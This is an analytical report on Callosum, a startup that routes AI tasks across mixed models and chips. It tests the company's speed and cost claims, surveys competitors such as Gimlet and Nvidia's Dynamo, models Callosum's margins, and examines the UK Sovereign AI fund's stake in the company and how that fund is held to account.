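For a whole task to become seven times faster through faster model calls alone, everything else must take less than a seventh of the original time. This is hard to achieve in computer use, where the agent often waits for pages to load. Callosum could have done it by choosing tasks with little waiting. Its system may also need fewer steps, since a more accurate agent has fewer mistakes to correct. Or the sevenfold figure may cover only the model calls. Kahn reports "seven times faster performance", which fits all three explanations.

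Faster inference can speed up a whole task much less than it speeds up the model calls, because the other steps still take time. Cerebras advertises inference up to 30 times faster than on GPUs. But it reports that its chips cut the delay across multi-step workflows by up to 50% for StackAI, a customer that builds agents for businesses, which makes those workflows at most twice as fast. If StackAI got the full 30-fold speedup, model calls had taken up only about half of the original time. StackAI also reported that flexible routing lowered the inference cost of a workflow by up to 20–35%, much less than Callosum's 70%, though the workloads and baselines may have little in common.

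A fast chip alone could explain August's fourfold speed-up. Xie and colleagues estimate that a Cerebras system is about 20 times as fast as current GPUs for one user. If model calls took 80% of the task's time and became 20 times faster, the whole task would be 4.2 times faster with the same model and no orchestration.

### A smaller model, a faster chip or better orchestration?

Callosum's system can beat a frontier model on GPUs by using a smaller model, running it on a faster chip, or dividing and assigning the work more cleverly. Customers can get smaller models and faster chips elsewhere. Cerebras, for example, says developers can start using its service with two changes to their code, because it accepts requests in OpenAI's format. Callosum's main competition may therefore be a single cheap model running on a single fast chip.

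The fund DCVC reports that Llama 70B, a fairly small open-weight model, running on Cerebras hardware matched GPT-5's accuracy at five times the speed and a fifth of the cost. This result is an example of the rival approach, since it used only one model on one kind of chip. Callosum may have added something by finding the combination, but a customer can now copy it from DCVC's post.

Chips can speed up large models too. OpenAI announced in June that it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at 750 tokens per second, according to mtslive's *The Sol Also Rises*. That is about seven times as fast as the fast mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Chips may also explain the 3.7-fold speed advantage over Luna. In *Small Models Have Arrived*, the software founder French-Owen (2026) reports regularly seeing Luna produce about 100 tokens per second. A system 3.7 times faster would produce 370, about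 half of what OpenAI promised for the more capable Sol.

Luna might also have done much of Round Treasury's work by itself. Recruitly's *OpenAI* (2026), a small test in September, found that Luna passed all 18 jobs, taking a median of 2.8 seconds and costing $0.0003 per task. One job was to turn a profile on a web page into structured data. In Fronset's benchmark, Luna scored 9.67 out of 10 on filling predefined fields, just behind the leader's 9.78. Scanned receipts are harder to process than clean text, so the comparison is loose, but Luna alone would be a much stronger baseline than a process that takes 15.9 seconds.

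A tester would need to run the same tasks on at least five set-ups to find out where the gains come from. The numbers below are invented, but the last row reproduces the improvements Callosum claimed in August. Each task in this example includes 20 seconds of work outside the model.

| Set-up | Cost per task | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model on GPUs | $1.00 | 100 seconds | 80% |
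| Frontier model on a fast chip | $1.50 | 24 seconds | 80% |
| Cheap model on GPUs | $0.10 | 60 seconds | 78% |
| Cheap model on a fast chip | $0.15 | 22 seconds | 78% |
| Orchestrated mixture of models and chips | $0.30 | 25 seconds | 88% |

The first and third rows isolate the effect of the smaller model, which saves 90 cents and lowers accuracy by two points. The first and second isolate the effect of the chip, which saves 76 seconds. The last two show the effect of orchestration, which adds 15 cents and three seconds and raises the success rate by ten points. All of Callosum's August claims would be true in this example, yet a customer could pay less and get a slightly faster answer without using Callosum.

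Orchestration could still be the best choice. The extra 15 cents per task buys ten more successes per hundred tasks, so each additional success costs $1.50. That is worth it for a customer who loses $5 on every failure, but not for one who can retry a failed task for a few cents.

The tester would have to give every set-up the same prompts and tools, as Kim and colleagues did when they compared teams of agents. Two more runs would separate the effects of the orchestration's parts. In one, a single cheap model would handle every block, which would show how much of any gain comes from dividing the task. In the other, a simple fixed rule would assign the blocks to models, which would show whether Callosum's predictor does better than such a rule.

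Callosum's best evidence for orchestration is the web-browsing experiment that Bertagnoli described in his talk. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, did the zooming and other image preparation for GPT-5.2. Callosum reported that this made those subtasks 11 times faster and 43 times cheaper, and that the whole system was 3 times faster and 3.7 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 alone.

These figures are consistent with one another. If s is the share of the original cost that went on the visual subtasks, and nothing else changed, then

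(1 − s) + s ÷ 43 = 1 ÷ 3.7, so s ≈ 75%.

The same calculation for time, using 11 instead of 43 and 3 instead of 3.7, gives 73%. An agent browsing by sight would plausibly spend about three-quarters of both its time and its money looking at pages. The savings would be smaller on work with fewer images. A fixed rule that sent every zoom to the small model might have achieved the same result.

The accuracy results from that experiment are harder to interpret. Callosum reported gains of 18% over GPT-5.2 and 25% over Gemini 2.5 on the shopping tasks in VisualWebArena, a public benchmark. AI Engineer points out that these are relative gains over complete agent systems, not bare models. An 18% relative gain would, for example, raise a pass rate from 50% to 59%. Some of the difference may come from the prompts and tools around each model.

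Another pairing, of the small Qwen model with the open-weight Kimi K2.5, was 1.3 times faster than Kimi alone and 18 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 alone. Because the cost comparison uses GPT-5.2 rather than Kimi as its baseline, much of the saving may come from Kimi's lower price, not from orchestration. A buyer would need the cost of Kimi alone to tell how much orchestration saves.

The long-document test used OOLONG, a public benchmark in which the answer depends on information spread through the text. GPT-5.2 cost about $3.75 per task, so the reported savings imply about 54 cents on Cerebras chips and 31 cents on SambaNova's. If both versions used the same models, the difference would help measure how much the choice of chip affects cost. But Bertagnoli gave no comparison of accuracy, and a low price means little without one. A fair test would also let GPT-5.2 search the document recursively,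 as Callosum's system did, because that method could save money with any model.

### The moving baseline

On 30 July, three weeks before Callosum announced its comparison with Luna, OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The invoice agent that uses 200,000 input and 20,000 output tokens would have cost 32 cents with Luna before the cut and 6.4 cents after it. The same job costs $2.40 with Claude Fable 5.2. A 70% saving would reduce that to 72 cents, still 11 times Luna's price, so Luna would be the cheaper choice if it can do the work.

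DCVC's comparison was even more out of date when the fund published it, because GPT-5 had come out a year earlier, in August 2025. OpenAI says that Luna performs about as well as frontier models from a year before, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. On those figures, Luna beat GPT-5 on both price and speed by more than the Llama model on Cerebras did. The two companies each tested on different tasks of their own choosing, but a customer in August 2026 had little reason to use GPT-5 as the standard.

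OpenAI's figure also gives a rough idea of how quickly a fixed baseline loses its value. If the price of a given level of performance falls to 6% in a year, and does so steadily, it falls by about 21% a month. After n months the price is 0.79ⁿ of what it was, and

0.79ⁿ = 0.30 when n ≈ 5.

A customer could match a 70% saving by waiting about five months and switching to a newer model. Matching the 75% saving that Callosum claimed in February would take about six months, until August. The true wait is probably longer for most work, because prices fall in jumps and OpenAI chose a flattering example just after a large cut. But French-Owen also saw a large price drop. A request for a personalised news site cost him about $1 with the previous generation of mid-priced models and about 10 cents with Luna.

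Callosum can use the new models too, and price cuts don't always hurt it. Suppose it spends 20 cents of its 30-cent task on a frontier model and 10 cents on a cheap one. An 80% cut in the cheap model's price reduces the total to 22 cents. If the task still costs $1 on the frontier model alone (Sol's prices didn't change in July), the saving grows from 70% to 78%. Cheaper small models therefore help Callosum as long as some steps still need a frontier model, but the customer no longer needs a router once a cheap model can handle every step.

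The best alternative to Callosum may also include some orchestration. OpenAI suggests using Sol to plan a coding job and Luna to carry it out, and has built multi-agent coordination into its API. In an afternoon, a competent customer could now assemble a stronger baseline than a single frontier model doing everything.

By 2 October, six weeks after Callosum's announcement, OpenAI had moved on to another generation of models (OpenAI, *A model guide for the GPT‑6 family*, 2026). The hardware baseline is also changing. Once NVIDIA pairs its GPUs with Cerebras's processors, as it agreed to do in December, "conventional GPU infrastructure" may include the chips Callosum used for its August results.

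## How could Callosum make money, and who competes with it?

Callosum's revenue depends on how much customers will pay for any savings its software makes. Its August announcement, on AlbionVC's site, lists enterprises, cloud operators and national computing programmes as customers.

### What each group would pay for

Enterprises would buy finished answers through the APIs, most likely paying by the token or task. DCVC expects demand to come from businesses that use many tokens and want to spend less on renting computing power.

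Cloud operators own chips from several makers and lose money whenever one sits idle. Take an operator with 10,000 accelerators that each earn $2 an hour when busy. If Callosum's software raised their use from 60% to 70% of the time, the operator would gain

10,000 × 8,760 hours × 0.10 × $2 ≈ $17.5 million a year,

which sets an upper limit on what it would pay for a licence.

A national computing programme might pay Callosum even if mixing chips saved nothing, to keep its data centres working when one supplier raises prices or stops selling. DCVC points out that the British government named Callosum in its AI hardware plan and that Callosum is part of a South Korean government initiative around Rebellions' chips. DCVC mentions no contract or payment in either case.

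Callosum's target customers were different in February. According to Kahn, it was then aiming at companies that build multi-agent systems and new chipmakers that wanted to show what their hardware could do at scale. By August the chipmakers had become partners. A young chipmaker may have little cash to spend on software, but it can offer early hardware and discounts.

Callosum gives no prices in its announcement or on its home page. Other sellers of inference are more open about pricing. Doubleword, for instance, advertises discounts of up to 50% for background work and up to 80% for jobs that can wait about a day. Callosum would find it harder to quote a price per token, because one task may use several models with different rates. A price per finished task would also be more useful to the buyer, because a model with a low token price can still be expensive if it needs many more tokens to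 finish the job, as Franzen points out in *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (2026).

### A reseller's margin

Cerebras is making its capacity available through Callosum's APIs, so Callosum is at least partly a reseller. It pays for chips and models, sells the result and keeps the difference:

gross margin = (price − cost of chips and models) ÷ price.

Suppose a task costs $1.00 on a frontier model alone and costs Callosum $0.30, in line with the 70% saving it reported. If Callosum charges $0.50, it keeps $0.20, a gross margin of 40%, and the customer saves 50%.

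That margin depends on keeping the chips busy. In the table, Callosum rents chips for $200,000 a month, enough for a million tasks, and pays another 10 cents per task for calls to other companies' models.

| Tasks per month | Revenue | Chips | Model calls | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 750,000 | $375,000 | $200,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
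| 500,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| 250,000 | $125,000 | $200,000 | $25,000 | −$100,000 |

Callosum would still have to pay its engineers out of the amounts in the last column. It could avoid the risk of idle chips by paying suppliers only for the tokens it used, but they would probably charge more per token.

Competition also limits what Callosum can charge. The cloud company DigitalOcean resells other companies' models at prices in line with the developers' own, according to its *Inference Pricing*, and charges nothing for the hub where customers manage them. Callosum would therefore struggle to add a markup to an ordinary model call. It has to earn its margin on work it divides and assigns better than the customer could.

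Selling speed may earn more. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras Faster Tokens Please* argues that the fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product. But Anthropic controls the price of its own model, while a company that sells an open-weight model on Cerebras chips competes with everyone else who does the same, including Cerebras.

Callosum could also sell only software. In February Akarca described to Kahn a product that spreads a customer's work across the customer's existing accounts with AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The customer would pay those companies directly, and Callosum would charge a fee, perhaps a share of the saving. If it took 20% of the 70 cents saved per task, it would earn 14 cents without renting any chips. But if a new model cut the cost of the frontier alternative from $1.00 to $0.40 and Callosum's cost stayed at $0.30, the saving would fall to 10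 cents and the fee to 2 cents.

AutoInference, a five-person Toronto startup that launched on 1 December, has a similar business model. It sells software that keeps adjusting how a customer's GPUs run AI models, and prices it relative to the computing bill it expects to reduce, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AutoInference sells the inference-tuning loop as software* (2026). An early customer, Ribbon, served twice as many users on the same GPUs at half the cost. If tuning can do that for other companies, they have less reason to try unfamiliar chips.

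### Gimlet

Gimlet Labs in San Francisco is Callosum's closest competitor. Its chief executive is Zain Asgar, whose study paired Nvidia and Intel chips. Gimlet's software splits a model's work between chips. The company sells the software through its own cloud or manages it on customers' premises. The software supports hardware from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Arm, Cerebras and d-Matrix, according to VCAOnline's *Now Valued at $3 Billion, Gimlet Labs Raises $300 Million*.

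Gimlet is also much larger. It raised $300 million in September at a $3 billion valuation, bringing its total funding to $392 million, more than three times Callosum's. Its investors include Arm, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gimlet Labs nabs $300M for its disaggregated inference platform* (2026). Gimlet reports that its customers include one of the top three AI labs and one of the top three cloud companies. It also reports billions of dollars in contracted revenue, according to Pulse 2.0's *Gimlet Labs Raises $300 Million Series B Led By Andreessen Horowitz*. Customers have promised to pay this money, but Gimlet still has to build much of the capacity to earn it.

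In October Gimlet announced plans for 100 megawatts of Cerebras-powered capacity and a target of up to 3,000 tokens per second (Lagonsin, *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed*, 2026). Gimlet will also be a launch partner for Cerebras's next system, the CS-4. Callosum has not disclosed a comparable order.

Gimlet has also taken on the physical side of mixing chips. *Investing in Gimlet*, a post by a16z, the venture firm that led the September round, explains that Nvidia and Cerebras systems need cooling water at different temperatures, so mixing them is sometimes "a plumbing problem". Callosum can leave this work to its suppliers as long as it rents its chips, but it then depends on which machines they have installed and what they charge.

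The main difference between the two companies is that Gimlet concentrates on running a given model across several chips, while Callosum also splits the task into blocks and chooses a model for each. This difference may not last, since Asgar's study already treated an agent's speech, search and language steps as separate pieces of work to assign to hardware.

### Nvidia's Dynamo and the Cerebras agreement

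Nvidia gives away Dynamo, open-source software that does part of Callosum's job by coordinating prefill and decode across many machines. The largest cloud companies have adopted it, according to NVIDIA's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and OCI Boost AI Inference Performance for Cloud Customers*. Nvidia can afford to charge nothing because better software helps it sell GPUs.

Under the agreement of 1 December 2026, Dynamo will also direct work between Nvidia's GPUs and the processors of Cerebras, Callosum's best-known partner. Nvidia's GB300 racks will read prompts, a step called prefill, and Cerebras's CS-3 systems will write answers, while a Cerebras program called KVPortal moves the cache between them, Peddie reports. Customers have begun installing the combined system in their own data centres, and Cerebras plans to offer it in its cloud before the end of the year. According to Nvidia, operators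 can also move the Nvidia GPUs to other work when demand for prefill drops, which leaves fewer machines idle.

A cloud operator that wants this pair of chips can now get the hardware and the coordinating software from their makers. Callosum can still offer pairings that Nvidia has no reason to support, such as two chips from its competitors. Callosum can also use Dynamo and concentrate on choosing models. But the agreement suggests that splitting one model between two chips will be hard to charge for, especially since Cerebras' *Disaggregated Inference* lists three other widely used programs that already support such splitting.

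### Other chipmakers, clouds and AI labs

Other chipmakers are also selling ready-made combinations of different chips. Nvidia licensed Groq's chip designs in December 2025 in a deal worth about $20 billion, and SambaNova and Intel announced a joint system in April 2026 that works with any maker's GPUs, according to ABI Research's *Inference Is Disaggregating*. AMD chose Cerebras's cloud as the first place to sell the two companies' joint system (AMD, 2026).

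Cloud companies control the data centres and already have the customers' accounts. In March Amazon (2026) announced a service that uses its Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras's for decode. The service is available only through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, so a business that already uses Bedrock could try it without signing a contract with a new supplier. Smaller clouds are also entering the market. General Compute, which specialises in alternatives to GPUs, has a $400 million loan facility and will sell inference on Cerebras systems from early 2027.

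AI labs control the models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sent easy questions to a quick model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length. OpenAI also matches models to chips, and in January 2026 it agreed to add 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing to its mix (OpenAI, 2026). A lab pays only the cost of running its models, whereas Callosum pays the list price, or a negotiated discount price, when it sends a hard block to one of them. But a lab is unlikely to send a customer's request to a competitor's cheaper model.

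### Neutrality, data and early access

DCVC bases its case for Callosum on that conflict of interest. It wants the company to become the "Switzerland" of orchestration, and argues that AI labs and large clouds combine other companies' products poorly because they want to sell their own. Amazon is a partial counterexample because Bedrock offers models from many developers and will now run some on another company's chips. Callosum's neutrality would be worth most to a customer who suspects that its cloud provider favours in-house chips.

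Reselling could weaken that neutrality. In the margin example, chips that Callosum has already rented cost it nothing extra to use, so it would have an incentive to send work to them even when a rival's chip suited the customer better. A company that sold only software would not have this incentive.

DCVC also compares Callosum with VMware, whose software let one computer run several operating systems. The comparison is more encouraging than DCVC makes it sound, because VMware remained the market leader for years after Microsoft began including a competing product with Windows Server in 2008. But servers changed slowly enough for customers to build their operations around VMware's software. AI models and prices change every few months, and customers can easily replace an API in a common format.

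Data from past workloads could make Callosum harder to copy. A company has to run roughly 1,600 tasks on each of two models to tell a 90% success rate from a 92% one. A small business might need months to collect that evidence, while Callosum could pool results from many customers and do so in days. The advantage is temporary because new models make some old results obsolete. Callosum also has to learn whether each task succeeded, and banks may refuse to share that. Large marketplaces and labs handle far more requests than Callosum, though a marketplace that only passes requests along may not find out which answers were right.

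Early access to chips gives Callosum time to prepare software before competitors can, but Gimlet's role in the CS-4 launch shows that chipmakers offer such access to several companies at once. Preparing the software may also become easier. Infinity, a startup that raised $15 million in July, is building software to get any AI chip running models within days, according to Dina's *Infinity raises $15M to make any AI chip inference-ready* (2026). If it works, both Callosum and its competitors could support more chips at lower cost.

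### Customers and partners who can do without Callosum

Some customers will build their own routers. Bill, the payments company, already has a frontier model write instructions that a cheaper model follows. If two engineers at $200,000 a year each could build and maintain such a system, and Callosum kept 20 cents per task, a customer would save money by doing the work itself above

$400,000 ÷ $0.20 = 2 million tasks a year.

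This assumes that the customer pays the same for chips and models as Callosum does and gets equally good results. Callosum could offer volume discounts, but its largest customers would still have the strongest reason to leave.

Callosum's partners have alternatives too. Cerebras sells computing power to OpenAI and has deals with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as Gimlet and General Compute. When it announced its partnership with Callosum, it emphasised reaching more customers in Europe, where it is adding 200 megawatts of capacity. Callosum is useful to Cerebras as a sales channel there. But if Cerebras ran short of chips, it would have good commercial reasons to serve its largest buyers first.

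### Falling shares and growing demand

Callosum raised its money before AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The fall doesn't reduce that cash, but investors in a later round may look at the prices of listed AI companies and offer less per share, which would dilute the founders and the state more.

The effect through suppliers could help or hurt Callosum. On 30 November Cerebras's shares closed about 46% below their May IPO price of $185, according to Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026). They rose by more than 19% the next day on the Nvidia agreement, although the companies disclosed no financial terms. A chipmaker with a low share price has to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount for new data centres. Lenders may also become more cautious about clouds such as General Compute, which borrow to buy chips. Either change would leave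 Callosum with less capacity to rent. But if clouds have already installed more chips than they have customers for, they may rent them out cheaply, which would widen a reseller's margin.

In a downturn, customers might look harder for savings, which would help Callosum, or cancel the AI projects it hopes to make cheaper.

Demand for inference has kept growing. Deloitte estimated that sales of chips designed for it would pass $50 billion in 2026, Kahn reports. More use gives Callosum more work to divide, and a shortage of GPUs would encourage customers to accept other chips. A shortage would also raise the cost of renting chips. If the monthly chip cost in the margin example rose from $200,000 to $300,000 and Callosum had promised its customers a fixed price, the most it could have left over would halve to $100,000. It would then need 750,000 tasks a month to break even, instead of 500,000.

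## How does the state's AI fund invest, and who checks it?

The Sovereign AI fund grew out of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the British government launched in January 2025. The fund chooses companies itself and buys shares in them directly. The British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank, more often puts its venture money into private funds that choose the companies, according to *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith. Travers Smith sees the influence of the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues for public support of companies in their risky early years. If the state keeps shares in return, a few great successes can pay for the failures.

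### Two departments and an uncertain budget

The fund opened in April 2026 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In July a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT, and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. The fact sheet doesn't mention the fund. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office shares governance of the fund with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). This fits the press releases from November, when the Cabinet Office announced three of the fund's investments, two of them jointly with DBIST.

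The government has since added to the original £500 million, but official figures for the increase conflict. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put it at £60 million four days before the October Budget, and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gave the same figure on Budget day. A month later, the Cabinet Office said the Budget had added £140 million. The larger figure may include money that the Treasury counted under another heading.

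It is also unclear how much of the original £500 million will buy shares. In April the UK government mentioned a £282 million offer to support startups' research and development. If that money comes out of the £500 million, £218 million is left for shares, enough for about 22 investments of £10 million each.

### Shares, supercomputers and visas

The fund offers each company between £1 million and £10 million, according to its home page, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*. The page's description for search engines gives a range of £1 million to £20 million. Boardwave (2026), a network of software executives, also reported a £20 million cap in April. The usual limit may be £10 million, with £20 million as the absolute maximum.

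An investment of £10 million would have been 13.6% of Callosum's £73.5 million round, and £20 million would have been 27%. A larger investment would have exceeded the fund's published limits.

The fund says it matches the terms private venture investors offer and adds help they can't provide. Companies can apply for up to a million free GPU hours on the AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. In April the fund gave six companies just over 3 million hours, which Sovereign AI valued at £14 million. At that rate, a full allocation of a million hours is worth roughly £4.7 million, nearly half as much as a £10 million investment.

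Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that by June more than 200 applicants had asked for over 67 million hours of this computing time. That is more than twenty times the April allocation. The fund responded by doubling the amount available to startups.

The visa offer is worth much less in money. Each company the fund invests in initially gets ten free visas for research staff, decided within one working day. Lewis Silkin's *Sovereign AI Fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent* (2026) puts the usual cost at £3,000 to £14,000 a person, so ten visas save a company £30,000 to £140,000. A company that has just raised £73.5 million can easily afford that. The quick decision could matter more, especially if a researcher has a competing offer from an American lab.

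The state can also become a customer. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes a scheme to spend up to £100 million on contracts with British startups and small companies. One of the scheme's first four challenges is to supply hardware or software that makes public computing more efficient and helps develop heterogeneous systems, which closely matches Callosum's product.

### How the fund chooses, and what it has bought

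The fund looks for companies in a few fields where it thinks Britain is strong. One is computing infrastructure, and the fund's home page mentions the "orchestration layer" that makes specialised chips work efficiently, so Callosum fits the fund's strategy well. James Wise, the fund's chair, said at the launch that each company also needs the potential for huge commercial success, Tech.eu reported.

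An investment committee, which the government describes as independent, makes most of the fund's decisions. It acts on behalf of the board of British Technology Investments Ltd, a government-owned company that makes the fund's equity investments. The board can decide exceptional cases itself, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund*.

By the end of November the fund had announced at least nine equity investments.

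| Announced in 2026 | Company | Business |
|---|---|---|
| April | Callosum | Software for mixed models and chips |
| By May | Ineffable Intelligence | Algorithms meant to discover new knowledge |
| By May | Isomorphic Labs | Drug design |
| July | CuspAI | Materials design |
| July | Olix | Chips for inference |
| October | Augur | Security |
| November | Potential Sciences | Computer models of chemistry |
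| November | Fractile | AI chips |
| November | Agon | Training and testing of autonomous defence systems |

Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) listed Callosum with Ineffable and Isomorphic in May. In a release dated 30 July, the UK government called Olix the fifth company to receive equity. The total is five only if it includes Callosum, whose round came three weeks later. Either the fund had already bought Callosum shares or signed an agreement, or officials were counting an investment that had only been promised.

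A third of these companies work on AI chips or the software that manages them. Olix is developing a family of inference chips that each handle a different part of a model's work, so its customers would need software to coordinate them. That would make Olix a natural partner for Callosum, although Callosum's published list of partners includes neither Olix nor Fractile. The concentration also adds risk because a slump in inference spending could hurt all three companies at once.

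The fund says it invests early, but some of its companies are already large. Fractile's November round raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A £10 million investment would have supplied at most 2% of that round and bought less than 0.2% of the company. Potential Sciences, a clearer case of early investment, raised an eight-figure sum from several smaller funds and received supercomputer time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

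### What £10 million would buy

Neither the size of the state's investment nor Callosum's valuation is public. An investment of £10 million, about $13.6 million at August's exchange rate, would buy 3.4% of the company if it were valued at $400 million after the round, or 1.7% at $800 million. Investing £20 million would double both percentages.

The stake can also be worked out without a valuation, from the share of the company that all the new investors bought:

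state's stake = state's share of the round × fraction of the company sold.

For comparison, Agon raised $70 million at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought 15.6% of the company. If Callosum had sold the same fraction for its $100 million, it would be worth about $640 million, and a £10 million cheque, 13.6% of the round, would have bought about 2.1% of the company.

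If the state started with 3.4% and Callosum then sold new shares amounting to 20% of the company in each of two further rounds, the state's stake would fall to about 2.2%. Callosum would then have to be worth $625 million for the state's shares to be worth what the state paid. For this one investment to return the fund's whole £500 million, Callosum would have to be worth about £23 billion.

### When buying shares is not a subsidy

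The Subsidy Control Act 2022 limits how British public bodies can favour particular businesses. Under the Act, financial assistance is a subsidy if it comes from public resources, gives an enterprise an economic advantage, benefits some enterprises over others, and could affect competition, investment or trade.

Buying shares in Callosum uses public money, benefits one company and could well affect competition. Whether the purchase is a subsidy therefore depends on whether it gives Callosum an economic advantage. Under the Act, it does so only if the terms are better than the company could reasonably have expected on the market.

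A public investor can show that its terms are normal by investing at the same time as private funds, on the same terms and with similar risks. The private funds should supply a significant part of the money. Lawyers call this arrangement *pari passu* investment, from the Latin for "on an equal footing".

Suppose Atomico pays $50 a share and the state pays the same for identical shares. Atomico wants a profit, so the price it pays is good evidence of the market price. If the state paid $62.50, its £10 million would buy shares worth £8 million, and the other £2 million would be an advantage to Callosum. Even at $50 a share, the state could give Callosum an advantage by accepting weaker rights than Atomico, such as agreeing to be repaid after Atomico if the company failed.

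Callosum's August round looks like an ordinary market investment, because a private fund led it and other private funds joined. The terms, which would settle whether it was, are unpublished. If the state had already made a binding promise to invest when the April announcement came out, it took its risk four months before Atomico's deal, and the August price would be weaker evidence that the April terms were normal.

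Classifying the investment as a purchase of shares on market terms, rather than a subsidy, also helps to keep the amount private. Public bodies normally have to record a subsidy of this size, including the amount, in a public database, but they do not have to record share purchases on market terms.

Grants are different, because no commercial investor gives money away. Innovate UK's *Sovereign AI*, a notice for one of the programme's grant competitions, treats the awards as subsidies. They come under a streamlined scheme, so officials do not have to assess each one against the Act's principles. Free supercomputer time probably also gives recipients an advantage. Some gave the fund a right of first refusal in return, but that may be worth much less than the computing time.

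Callosum's money from ARIA, the state research funder, is also a grant, so it doesn't reduce the founders' stakes. By contrast, selling £1 million of shares at a $400 million valuation would reduce the existing owners' combined stake by about a third of a percentage point. ARIA gets research in return for its grant, but no direct profit if Callosum's value rises.

ARIA also funds the Scaling Inference Lab, where Callosum works with the hardware makers Oriole Networks and Lumai. Callosum writes software for unfamiliar chips, and early access to working machines lets it find faults before its customers do. That access may help it more than equivalent funding would.

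### Would the round have closed without the state?

Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* says the fund will concentrate on areas where government support can be decisive in building a world-leading company. That standard is hard to meet, and investing on market terms makes it harder. To show that it isn't giving a subsidy, the fund points to private investors who accept the same terms, but if enough of them do, the company doesn't need the state's money.

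The two aims are compatible when private investors like the terms but can't fill the round. A small fund might lead a £10 million round with £4 million and find no one to supply the rest. Callosum was in a much stronger position. Plural had already backed it in February, and by August it had attracted Atomico, DCVC and others. If the state put in £10 million, the other investors would have had to put in about 16% more to replace it. If they had refused, Callosum could still have raised about $86 million.

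The round would therefore very probably have closed at or near its full size without the state. If there was a 90% chance that other investors would have replaced the £10 million, the state's purchase added only £1 million to Callosum's expected funding. A £20 million investment would have been harder to replace, so the case that it increased Callosum's funding would be somewhat stronger.

The state may still have helped Callosum before the round by showing confidence in it. In April the company had been publicly known for less than two months, and a government announcement could have drawn the attention of investors and customers. Travers Smith similarly argues that public contracts can show other investors that a young company's product works. But Atomico could judge Callosum for itself, and hired lawyers to examine the company's products and contracts. A government endorsement probably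 matters more to a bank or a foreign ministry deciding whether to trust a small supplier.

Supercomputer access would be hard for private investors to match, but Callosum wasn't among the six companies that received it in April. The government presents supercomputer time mainly as a way to train models, whereas Callosum needs to test inference on many kinds of chip. The public machines could become more useful to Callosum as they add different chips. On 7 December the government announced contracts worth £146.8 million with Fractile, Olix and Lumai, according to DBIST's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). Fractile and Lumai both said their hardware would go into the AI Research Resource, so its operators will have more kinds of chip to manage.

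The fund may also help keep companies in Britain. Many British founders leave for the United States once their companies reach a certain size, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI*. But Travers Smith notes that the fund relies on incentives and doesn't require its companies to stay. A holding of 2% or 3% wouldn't normally let the state stop a move or a sale, unless it had negotiated a special right. The government can block some foreign takeovers on national security grounds without owning shares.

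Travers Smith doubts that early funding is the main problem. It argues that British startups can find seed money, but that domestic investors have too little capital to provide the much larger sums companies need to grow. The European Union's planned Scaleup Europe Fund will have €5 billion and make investments of €100 million or more. Callosum's round was called a seed round but was closer to that size, so a £10 million cheque could do little to meet this kind of shortage. Wise responds that the fund can introduce its companies to larger investors and to the British Business Bank, which also invested in Ineffable and Fractile.

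Even if the round would have closed without the state, taxpayers haven't necessarily lost money. If the price was fair, the state exchanged £10 million in cash for shares worth £10 million, and it will profit if Callosum succeeds. The state could instead have made ten £1 million investments in companies that private funds had passed over, although the funds probably would have had good reason to reject many of them.

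### Who answers for the money

The board of British Technology Investments sits above the investment committee and reviews the fund's performance, while a separate strategy board oversees the whole programme. Officials will judge it by aims that include growing important AI companies, keeping them in Britain and attracting private capital, according to the ministerial answer. It is hard to tell from results like these whether the state's money made a difference. If Callosum grows and stays in London, officials could count it as a success even if Atomico's money would have produced the same outcome without the state's.

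Each department has an accounting officer, a senior civil servant who answers to Parliament for its spending. In its last statement on the subject, DSIT (2026) said that its accounting officer usually remained responsible even when a separate public body managed the money. Because the fund is divided between the Cabinet Office and DBIST, it is less obvious which official MPs should question about a bad investment.

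Accounting officers can object to a decision, as one did in 2020 when ministers wanted to spend about £400 million on shares in OneWeb, a bankrupt satellite operator. The officer, the business department's acting permanent secretary, warned that the state might lose its entire investment and asked for a written order before going ahead. Ministers gave the order, and the department published the letters, which put the objection on record. OneWeb survived and merged with the French operator Eutelsat in 2023, leaving Britain with a minority stake in the combined company. An investment of £10 million is much less likely to prompt such a letter.

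The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, can examine whether spending gives value for money. Auditors will learn little from the fund's returns for several years, because startups take a long time to succeed and weak ones often fail sooner. Until then, they could check whether the committee recorded why each company needed public money and what private investors were paying.

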